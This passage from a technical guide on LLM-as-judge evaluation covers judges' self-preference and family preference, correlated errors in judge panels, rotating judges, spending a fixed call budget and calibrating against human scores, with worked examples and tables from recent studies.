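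Polished language doesn't explain GPT-4o's high ratings for Bielik. The committee found Bielik's text too brief to understand and lacking in legal terms, yet GPT-4o gave it 8 of 10 for language and overrated its substance by 72 points, the largest gap of all. GPT-4o may have been unable to check the law, or it may have given high marks to anything that looked like a judgment.

Comparing judgments that differ only in polish would help separate these explanations. The company can do the same with its tax answers by repeating the four-cell test with polished and plain wording instead of confident and hedged wording. If polishing a wrong answer raises its score by 2 points but polishing a correct one raises it by only 0.2, the judge is missing mistakes when they are well presented. If wrong answers score high in both versions, changing their style won't help, and the company needs a judge that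 can check tax law.

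## Testing for a preference for the judge's own style

The company's judge might run on the same model as its assistant. If it scores the assistant's answers higher than their quality justifies, that bias is called self-preference. If the judge is a different model from the same developer, the bias is called family preference. Familiarity may cause both biases, because a judge may favour text that it can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

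A judge from another developer may still find the assistant's style familiar. Developers often train small models on text from larger ones, so the assistant may have learned to write from the judge's answers. In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues reported that judges favour models trained on data the judges generated.

### When a model is right to prefer its own answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tended to prefer their own summaries of news articles. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text.

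A strong model acting as a judge should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. If it wrote the better summary for 80 of 100 articles, an unbiased judge would pick its summary 80 times. How often a judge picks its own answers therefore depends on both its bias and the quality of those answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two by using pairs in which they know, or at least have an independent verdict on, which answer is better. They then split a judge's excess votes for itself into two parts:

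excess votes = unearned credit − unrecognised merit

Unearned credit is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is worse, times the probability that the judge picks that answer anyway. Unrecognised merit is the share on which its own answer is better, times the probability that it picks the other answer.

Suppose a judge wrote the better answer to 60 of 100 questions, and it picks its own answer with a probability of 0.9 on those 60 and 0.4 on the other 40. Its unearned credit, from picking its own answer when it isn't the better one, is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Its unrecognised merit, from rejecting its own answer when it is the better one, is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The judge votes for itself 70% of the time although its answer is better only 60% of the time, an excess of 0.10. If it had rejected more of its own better answers, the excess could have been zero with the same unearned credit,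 so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on the 0.4 probability that it picks its own answer on the other 40 questions.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Even that 0.4 may not be self-preference. These are questions that the judge got wrong, so it may not know the right answer and may be close to guessing. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and compared both with the same reference answer:

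self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

They reran four earlier experiments this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. In the table, a "worse answer" is one that was incorrect or lost to the reference answer. The figures are probabilities in percent.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference |
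|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Competition maths | 54 | 34 | +20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Competition maths | 31 | 36 | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 42 | +23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Multiple-choice questions | 43 | 42 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 39 | 32 | +7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49 | 67 | −18 |

Gemma accepts 43% of its own wrong answers, but in the control it accepts other models' wrong answers just as often, so the 43% is not evidence of self-preference. Qwen and Llama 3.3 still accept their own wrong answers clearly more often than other models'.

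The last row is for the kind of test that Panickssery and colleagues ran, and there the effect reverses. This may be because the replacement summaries, which came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, were better than GPT-4's, rather than because GPT-4 is biased against its own. A summary can lose to the reference and still be better than GPT-4's. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Over all their experiments, the judges and their replacements won about equally often (the correlation was 0.85), but they may not have been evenly matched in each one.

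On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, a share that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to judges' uncertainty. This figure is a plain average of percentage reductions and excludes the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because those judges preferred the other model's wrong answer to their own. Counting these as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The average is also not typical of large judges. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the reduction was 60–69% on the three tasks it took part in.

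According to the paper's abstract, only 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, while the introduction says that 50% lose their significance. In the main table, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset still show significant self-preference at the usual 5% threshold.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before judging had no consistent effect. On maths, Qwen 2.5 14B's remaining self-preference rose from −3 to 18 points, while Qwen 2.5 32B's fell from 12 to 8.

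### Comparing judges on the same answers

Another way to control for differences in quality is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test for family preference in four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 questions, in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers.

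A judge's support for a family is the family's average score across that judge's comparisons. A family scores 1 if it wins a comparison in both orders and 0 if it loses in both. If the verdict reverses when the order is swapped, as it did for 55% of pairs, each family scores 0.5.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three can miss bias when the families' answers differ in quality. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the other families an average of 0.501, a difference of only −0.004. But Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, so an unbiased judge would have given them much less. The other three judges gave them an average of 0.421, so the Yi judge was 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076 more generous to the same answers.

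| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Difference across families | Difference across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

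(Llama's last figure comes from unrounded numbers.) Qwen looks by far the most biased judge when families are compared, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers, but Qwen and Yi look equally biased when judges are compared.

This follows from writing each judge's support as a sum:

support = 0.5 + strength of the family's answers + match between judge and family

For Yi, the strength is −0.060 and the match is +0.057. The difference across families contains both, so they nearly cancel, while the difference across judges contains only the match, because all four judges saw the same answers. Each difference is 4/3 times the sum of the terms it contains, because it subtracts the average of the other three families or judges. The match is an interaction, like the one in the four-cell test for hedging, and shows whether the effect of the judge depends on which family wrote the answers.

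A judge from the same family as the model it was judging added 6.7 percentage points of support on average across the four families, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. For comparison, neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval were typically 1.1 points apart, although AlpacaEval reports win rates, which aren't quite the same measure.

Two people also labelled 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. Adding their verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. This is a modest check on quality, since the two agreed on just two thirds of the pairs.

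Other experiments have found smaller or opposite effects. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often judges picked answers from smaller models in their own family with how often other judges picked them. The Gemma judge was 3.8% more favourable to its own family and the Llama judge 2.6%, but the Qwen judge was 2.8% less favourable.

### Text that the judge finds easy to predict

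A language-model judge can compute how probable each token in an answer was, given the text before it. These probabilities are high if the answer uses phrases that the judge would have used. Awuni and colleagues recorded them for the first 400 characters of every answer. A typical token had a probability of about 50% when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, and 25% when it didn't.

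They then used a regression to predict each judge's support from whether the family matched and from the strength, length and style of the answers. When they added how predictable the answers were to the judge, the coefficient for a matching family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

The 61% is not the share of family preference that familiarity causes. Models in one family learn from similar data, which could separately make their answers easy for each other to predict and similar to the answers they rate highly. Predictable text may also be clearer. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can also change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing the effect more directly by changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

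The company could approximate that test by having a model from a third family reword 40 of the assistant's answers while keeping every fact. If the company's judge scores the reworded copies lower than the originals and judges from other families don't, familiar phrasing probably raised the original scores. If every judge scores the copies lower, the rewording made the answers worse.

### Self-preference under explicit criteria

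A rubric made of yes-or-no criteria might seem to leave little room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often each of 12 judges marked them as passed. These are some of the results for code:

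| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of the 12 and had the highest ratio. It was also the best at programming, so its few mistakes were probably harder to spot than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues compared it with one strong model at a time, on tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12.

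For instructions such as "no commas", the effect was much smaller. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were clearly higher than chance would explain.

Self-preference also shifted average scores when the criteria needed more judgement. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, judges check answers against criteria written by physicians to produce a score out of 100. Pombal and colleagues took each judge's score for a model, subtracted the score from a majority vote of five judges, and then removed the judge's average leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many, while Llama 4 Maverick gave itself 0.2 too few. A bonus of 4.6 points corresponds to about 0.4 on the company's scale.

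The company has one advantage because its judge sees each answer alone. In the tests with programmatic instructions, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored them separately. Judges showed no less self-preference when they checked criteria one by one than when they gave a single overall score.

These results agree with those of Roytburg and colleagues for some judges but not for others. Each ratio can be converted into the percentage of apparent self-preference that their control would remove. Gemma's ratio of 1.0 means that it was just as wrong about other models' failures as about its own, so the control would remove nearly all its apparent self-preference. For GPT-5, a ratio between 5 and 12 means that the control would remove only about 8–20%. Roytburg and colleagues tested older and mostly weaker judges, so their figure of 89.6% may not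 apply to strong recent models.

GPT-5's remaining preference may still have little to do with style. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the code, it could misread the problem the same way when checking the code. Roytburg and colleagues tried to allow for this in their own experiments by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but less certain.

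Pombal and colleagues also found a smaller role for familiarity than Awuni and colleagues did. A judge's ratio for its own code averaged 1.48 even among the answers it could predict most easily. The ratio depended more on whether the judge recognised its own code, and was 1.88 when it did and 0.72 when it didn't. The two findings are compatible because Pombal and colleagues studied a judge's own mistakes, while Awuni and colleagues studied its family's answers to open-ended questions, where part of the preference also remained after the adjustment.

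### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

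LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%, which gives a self-preference of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

The method has two weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so a gap of 0.25 doesn't guarantee equal quality. The baseline also fails to remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. It counts every pair of answers in both directions, once with each answer as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but a judge that favors long answers and also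 writes them will still appear to prefer its own.

Both the study and Roytburg and colleagues found that self-preference is far from universal, but their results differ for particular models. Llama 3.1 8B has a self-preference of +7 points in one and −6 in the other, although both used questions from AlpacaEval. Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly favoured its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, scores −15 in this study.

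Claude's negative result may also need a different interpretation once it is compared with other judges' choices on the same pairs. Most judges might also have picked the other answer, just as most preferred other families' answers to Yi's. Claude could then often reject its own answers and still choose them more often than any other judge does.

### A check with judges from several families

Recent models can show a clear preference for their own answers when several judges rate the same set. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. The models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written which.

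On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges did this, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by 0.09 positions.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. When Zarei and colleagues made the same comparison for GPT-OSS-120B, its verdicts on its own summaries were within 1.5 percentage points of the other judges' verdicts. The summaries were all nearly the same length, though, and the experiment could have missed a small effect.

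Rankings have the advantage that leniency can't affect them. With scores, Ansari and colleagues subtract the average of the outside judges' scores from the score given by the answer's own model, and that difference can be positive just because the judge is lenient with everyone. The company therefore also needs answers from other families. Suppose its assistant and its judge are both from family A. It collects answers to the same 200 questions from a model in family B and one in family C, and has a judge from each family score all 600 answers. These are the average scores:

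| | Assistant's answers (A) | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8.6 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Judge B | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Judge C | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

Judge A scores the assistant 0.6 points higher than judge B does. On C's answers, which neither judge's family wrote, judge A is still 0.3 points higher, so half of the gap is ordinary leniency. The other half is the interaction between judge and family:

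family preference = (8.6 − 8.0) − (7.9 − 7.6) = 0.3

Using judge C and B's answers instead gives (8.6 − 7.7) − (8.1 − 7.5), which is also 0.3. With real scores, the two results won't match this closely, so the company can average them.

Two families would not be enough to show which judge favours its own. With only A and B, the calculation would be (8.6 − 8.0) − (8.1 − 8.1) = 0.6, which adds judge A's preference for A to judge B's preference for B. If only judge B favoured its own family, the company could wrongly attribute the preference to judge A.

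With one run per score, variation between runs gives each of these 0.3 figures a margin of error of about ±0.17. The actual margin will be wider because judges also disagree about individual answers. To estimate it, the company should calculate the difference separately for each question and use the spread of those 200 results.

A company with expert ratings can use a regression instead. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) predicts a judge's scores from reference scores, with separate terms for the judge's own answers and for answers from other models in its family. The regression can separate self-preference from family preference if the data include both kinds of answer.

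The interaction shows that judge A treats its own family's answers differently, but not whether the extra 0.3 is deserved. Judge A may score the assistant higher because it detects strengths that the other two judges miss. The reference scores settle this because they come from someone who knows the subject.

The company's original report could not have revealed any of this. An extra 0.3 on every score doesn't change the standard deviations, as in the case where all the answers are twice as long. Every score in that report comes from the same judge rating the same assistant, so they all include the extra credit, and the report has no scores without it for comparison.

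## Averaging over several judges

Judges A, B and C gave the company's assistant average scores of 8.6, 8.0 and 7.7. The company could publish the average of all three, 8.1. Judge A's extra 0.3 points for its own family would then raise the published score by only 0.1, and the judges' random errors would partly cancel out. But if all three judges miss the same mistakes in the tax answers, averaging their scores won't correct for that.

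A panel is a group of judges whose scores or verdicts an evaluator combines. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose k judges score the same answer. Each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors is kσ² plus ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

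variance of the average error = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

Five judges with independent errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6σ², which 1.7 independent judges could also do. This is the effective number of judges:

effective number = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent judges.

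| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. Averaging does not reduce a leniency that all the judges share, even if ρ is 0.

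### Why agreement doesn't rule out shared errors

Judges can agree because they are right, but also because they were trained on similar text or share a preference. In Soumik's formatting test, four of the five judges chose Markdown much more often than two people did. A panel of those four would have agreed closely with one another and still differed from the people.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal a shared error without an outside reference or extra assumptions. If every judge rates an answer two points too high, the differences between their scores stay the same.

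To estimate ρ, the company therefore needs gold labels, ratings that it knows or trusts to be correct. It subtracts the gold label from each judge's score and correlates the remaining errors. Correlating the raw scores can give a very different result:

| Answer | Expert | Judge A | Judge B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | −1 | +1 |
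| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The two judges' scores correlate at 0.89 because both judges can tell good answers from bad ones, but their errors are uncorrelated. Averaging the two scores halves the mean squared error, from 1 to 0.5, as the formula predicts for two independent judges.

Estimating ρ requires a fair number of answers. With 60 expert ratings, a correlation of 0.4 between two judges' errors has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.59. Mistakes in the gold labels also make ρ look too high, because if an expert wrongly gives a good answer a 5, every judge appears to overrate it. This may have happened in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where three language-model judges repeated another model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. The paper considers one possible explanation, that the criteria clearly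 pointed to one answer and the label to another.

### Measurements of shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

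The same researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to the company's task. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. With that correlation, no panel is worth more than 1.5 independent judges. But these ratings are subjective, and part of the correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on four tasks. In three of them, the judges drew conclusions from short texts, and the gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two answers.

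| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

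The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, because nobody can identify the best judge without gold labels. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Using a panel can still protect a company from relying on a bad judge.

Voting can also be less accurate than the best single model when models answer questions rather than judge answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that pairwise correlations understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all models failed together on open-ended maths, code and science questions.

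Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's MNLI test, the correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why even a clear fall in correlation may achieve little. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

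p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation ρ between their mistakes is 0.36. Both judges then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces these shared mistakes to 8.2%. Using judges that each accept only 10% of false claims reduces them to 4.2%, even if ρ stays at 0.36. In the actual experiment, with classifiers that read models' internal activations, pairing different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, shared mistakes rose slightly.

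### Differences between judges in MÖVE

Even when judges share many errors, scores can differ far more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* ranks 39 models, partly with scores from GPT-4o mini. As a check, GPT-4o mini scored 200 samples per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

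Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 also scored samples. On faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to its source, Mistral gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. The gap of 0.075 is more than five times the width of the interval for repeated faithfulness scores, 0.014. It is also large compared with the gaps in the ranking, where the models' summarisation scores ran from 0.46 to 0.78 and neighbouring models were on average less than 0.01 apart.

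Besides differing in severity, the judges ranked answers differently, with rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.68, depending on the quality scored. GPT-4o mini often rejected an answer unless the source stated the point explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Averaging these two judges would mix two definitions of faithfulness. The developers kept the single strict judge, partly to save money, and argue that strictness suits public administration. A company with a clear definition of quality may do better by putting it in the prompt than by averaging judges that interpret a vague prompt differently.

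### Rotating judges over the answers

If the company does want a panel, it doesn't have to pay for every judge to score every answer. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu and colleagues give the variance of a model's average score for n questions, m answers per question and k judges drawn from a panel of K:

variance = σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(rest)/(nmk) + [σ²(judge)/k] × (K − k)/(K − 1)

The "rest" includes run noise and judges' disagreements about particular answers. The judge term isn't divided by n, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions, with one answer per question and one judge, the judge term is 0.427 and the other terms add up to 0.015.

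The judge term disappears if the evaluator uses the whole panel. *CyclicJudge* does this by rotating the judges. The evaluator shuffles the questions, then gives the first answer to the first judge, the second to the second judge, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. Each judge scores an equal share, so differences in severity cancel in the average. With one answer per question, this requires no more ratings than using a single judge.

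Zhu and colleagues compared four ways to use the same number of calls to rank five models. They repeated each 5,000 times and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice.

| Method | Different top model, 5 calls per question | Different top model, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 7% |
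| All five judges on each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

Five calls per question can score one answer with all five judges or, with rotation, five different answers with one judge each. Rotation therefore helps most when a model's answers vary. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, all three multi-judge methods always identified the panel's top model, while using the same judge throughout missed it 20% of the time.

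The reference in this test is the panel's own average, so the results don't show which ranking people would prefer.

The company should rotate the judges within each topic, so that each of five judges scores four of the 20 tax answers. If one severe judge scored all 20, the tax answers would look worse than they are. Rotated scores are poor for finding weak answers, because a low score may just mean that the answer went to a severe judge. Differences in severity between judges also inflate the SD between answers.

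### Choosing judges for each answer

A panel can also have different members for different answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, call their version of this Jury-on-Demand. It has four steps:

1. Ten judges score a set of texts that people have already rated.
2. For each judge and each quality, a classifier learns to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. It uses features such as length, readability and topic.
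3. For a new answer, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability.
4. It averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

If two chosen judges give a 9 and an 8, and their predicted reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the weighted average is (0.9 × 9 + 0.6 × 8)/1.5 = 8.6.

The researchers measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. On whether answers were grounded in retrieved documents, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a fixed weighted average fitted to human ratings, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the plain average of all ten judges. The fixed weighted average therefore achieved most of the improvement over the plain average without choosing judges for each answer. Jury-on-Demand had a larger advantage on completeness for one set of questions, where it scored 0.54 and none of the alternatives scored more than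 0.42.

The method needs many human ratings, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. It can't help much when every judge rates poorly, as happened with long answers. Attempts to correct judges that consistently scored too high or too low sometimes made the bias worse. For a company with 60 expert ratings, using them to check one judge or a small panel is probably more realistic.

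### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the company can afford 600 judge calls. Its variance components are 0.81 for questions and 0.36 for runs, and a pilot with several judges suggests 0.40 for differences in severity. If it wants a figure that doesn't depend on which judges it happened to choose, the variance of the overall average on these ten topics is roughly

σ²(judge)/number of judges + σ²(question)/number of questions + σ²(run)/number of calls

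| Use of 600 calls | Judge part | Question part | Run part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one judge, three runs | 0.400 | 0.0041 | 0.0006 | 0.64 |
| 600 questions, one judge, one run | 0.400 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.63 |
| 200 questions, three judges, one run each | 0.133 | 0.0041 | 0.0006 | 0.37 |
| 200 questions, five judges in rotation, three per answer | 0.080 | 0.0041 | 0.0006 | 0.29 |
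| 600 questions, five judges in rotation, one per answer | 0.080 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.29 |

The company should use more judges, because 400 new questions would barely help. A pilot with five judges gives only a rough estimate of the judge component, but even at 0.14, the low end of its 95% interval, it would be far larger than the other two components. The standard errors don't include bias that all the judges share.

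Which component is largest depends on what the company wants to know. If it uses the same judge to compare this month's assistant with next month's, the judge's severity cancels out. With new questions each month, the question component is then nearly seven times the run component, so the company should ask more questions. If it wants to rate individual answers, more questions don't help, and it has to choose between adding judges and adding runs. In Kishore's simulated data, one run of each of three models gave a relative coefficient of .87, compared with .78 for five runs of one model. Calling another judge averages out some of the first judge's quirks as well as run noise, so it usually helps more than running the first judge again, unless the other judge is much worse.

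For comparing several assistants, a judge's preference for particular assistants matters more than its severity. Anand shows that with one judge, the relative coefficient can't exceed

σ²(assistant)/[σ²(assistant) + σ²(assistant × judge)]

however many questions the evaluator asks. With six current judges to choose from, this limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench and 0.92 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark. Reaching a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions took five judges on MT-Bench but only one on Arena-Hard.

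A better prompt can reduce the need for a larger panel. Anand also scored MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own prompt, ten-point scale and reference answers instead of a generic rubric. On matched data from eight judges, this cut the number needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

If the company still has calls left for repeat runs, it should give more of them to answers whose scores vary more, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes. An answer with a run SD of 1.0 needs four times as many runs as one with an SD of 0.5 for the same margin of error. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices.

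## Checking the average against human ratings and known answers

The manager took the 8.6 to mean that people who know about tax and cooking would also rate the answers near 8.6. To check this, the company has to ask such people to rate some of the answers, then compare both the level and the order of the scores, because a judge can rank answers much as people do and still score them all too high or too low.

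### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The audit of essay scoring in *LLM Judges as Raters* measured how far apart judges can be. Sunkavalli, who ran it, fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. Twelve judges then scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. These are some of the results for the Brazilian essays:

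| Judge | Average distance from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart, a difference that correlations don't measure. The judge with the highest correlation, Claude Opus 4.6, scored essays 147 points below the human marks.

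The human scores are an imperfect reference because they come from websites that mark students' practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. If those markers were generous, the −189 overstates how severe Claude Sonnet 4.6 is. The 219-point difference between judges doesn't depend on the human scores, because it comes from the judges' own scores on the same essays.

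The English essays had a better reference because two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15–33% of it. Every judge scored all four sets of essays lower than the human raters did.

Sunkavalli also split the variance of the Brazilian scores into components:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
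| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's severity on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge's severity on particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If the first two rows count as real differences between essays, a single score from one judge has a relative coefficient of 0.72 and an absolute coefficient of 0.60. Repeating the run reduces only the last row. When only run noise counted as error, nine of the 12 judges had a reliability of at least 0.8 after one run. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two human raters.

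### What calibration can and can't fix

To calibrate a judge, an evaluator compares its scores with human scores on a sample of answers and adjusts the judge's other scores accordingly. Sunkavalli tried three adjustments, each based on 100 human-scored essays, and measured the error on other essays. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score, averaged over the judges.

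| Adjustment | Error on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average gap | 160 |
| Match the average and SD of the human scores | 154 |
| Match the human scores percentile by percentile | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to bring the error down to 167 points, so the first ten provide most of the gain from subtracting the average gap. The percentile method did worse than the simpler ones because 100 essays are too few to estimate a distribution. The remaining 154 points of error come from disagreements about particular essays, and some of these are probably due to mistakes in the human scores.

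An error this large can change whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores by their average gap from the human scores reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

Subtracting one number also assumes that a judge is equally severe on good and bad essays. The judges were more severe on the better essays in two of the four English sets, but not in a third, and in the fourth they were more severe on the worse ones. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater, so that the raters' mistakes wouldn't create a false pattern. The company should check whether the gap between judge and expert differs between weak and strong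 answers.

### When the judge's version changes

A calibration applies to one version of a judge. In the same audit, all five changes of version moved the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Change of version | Change in the average score |
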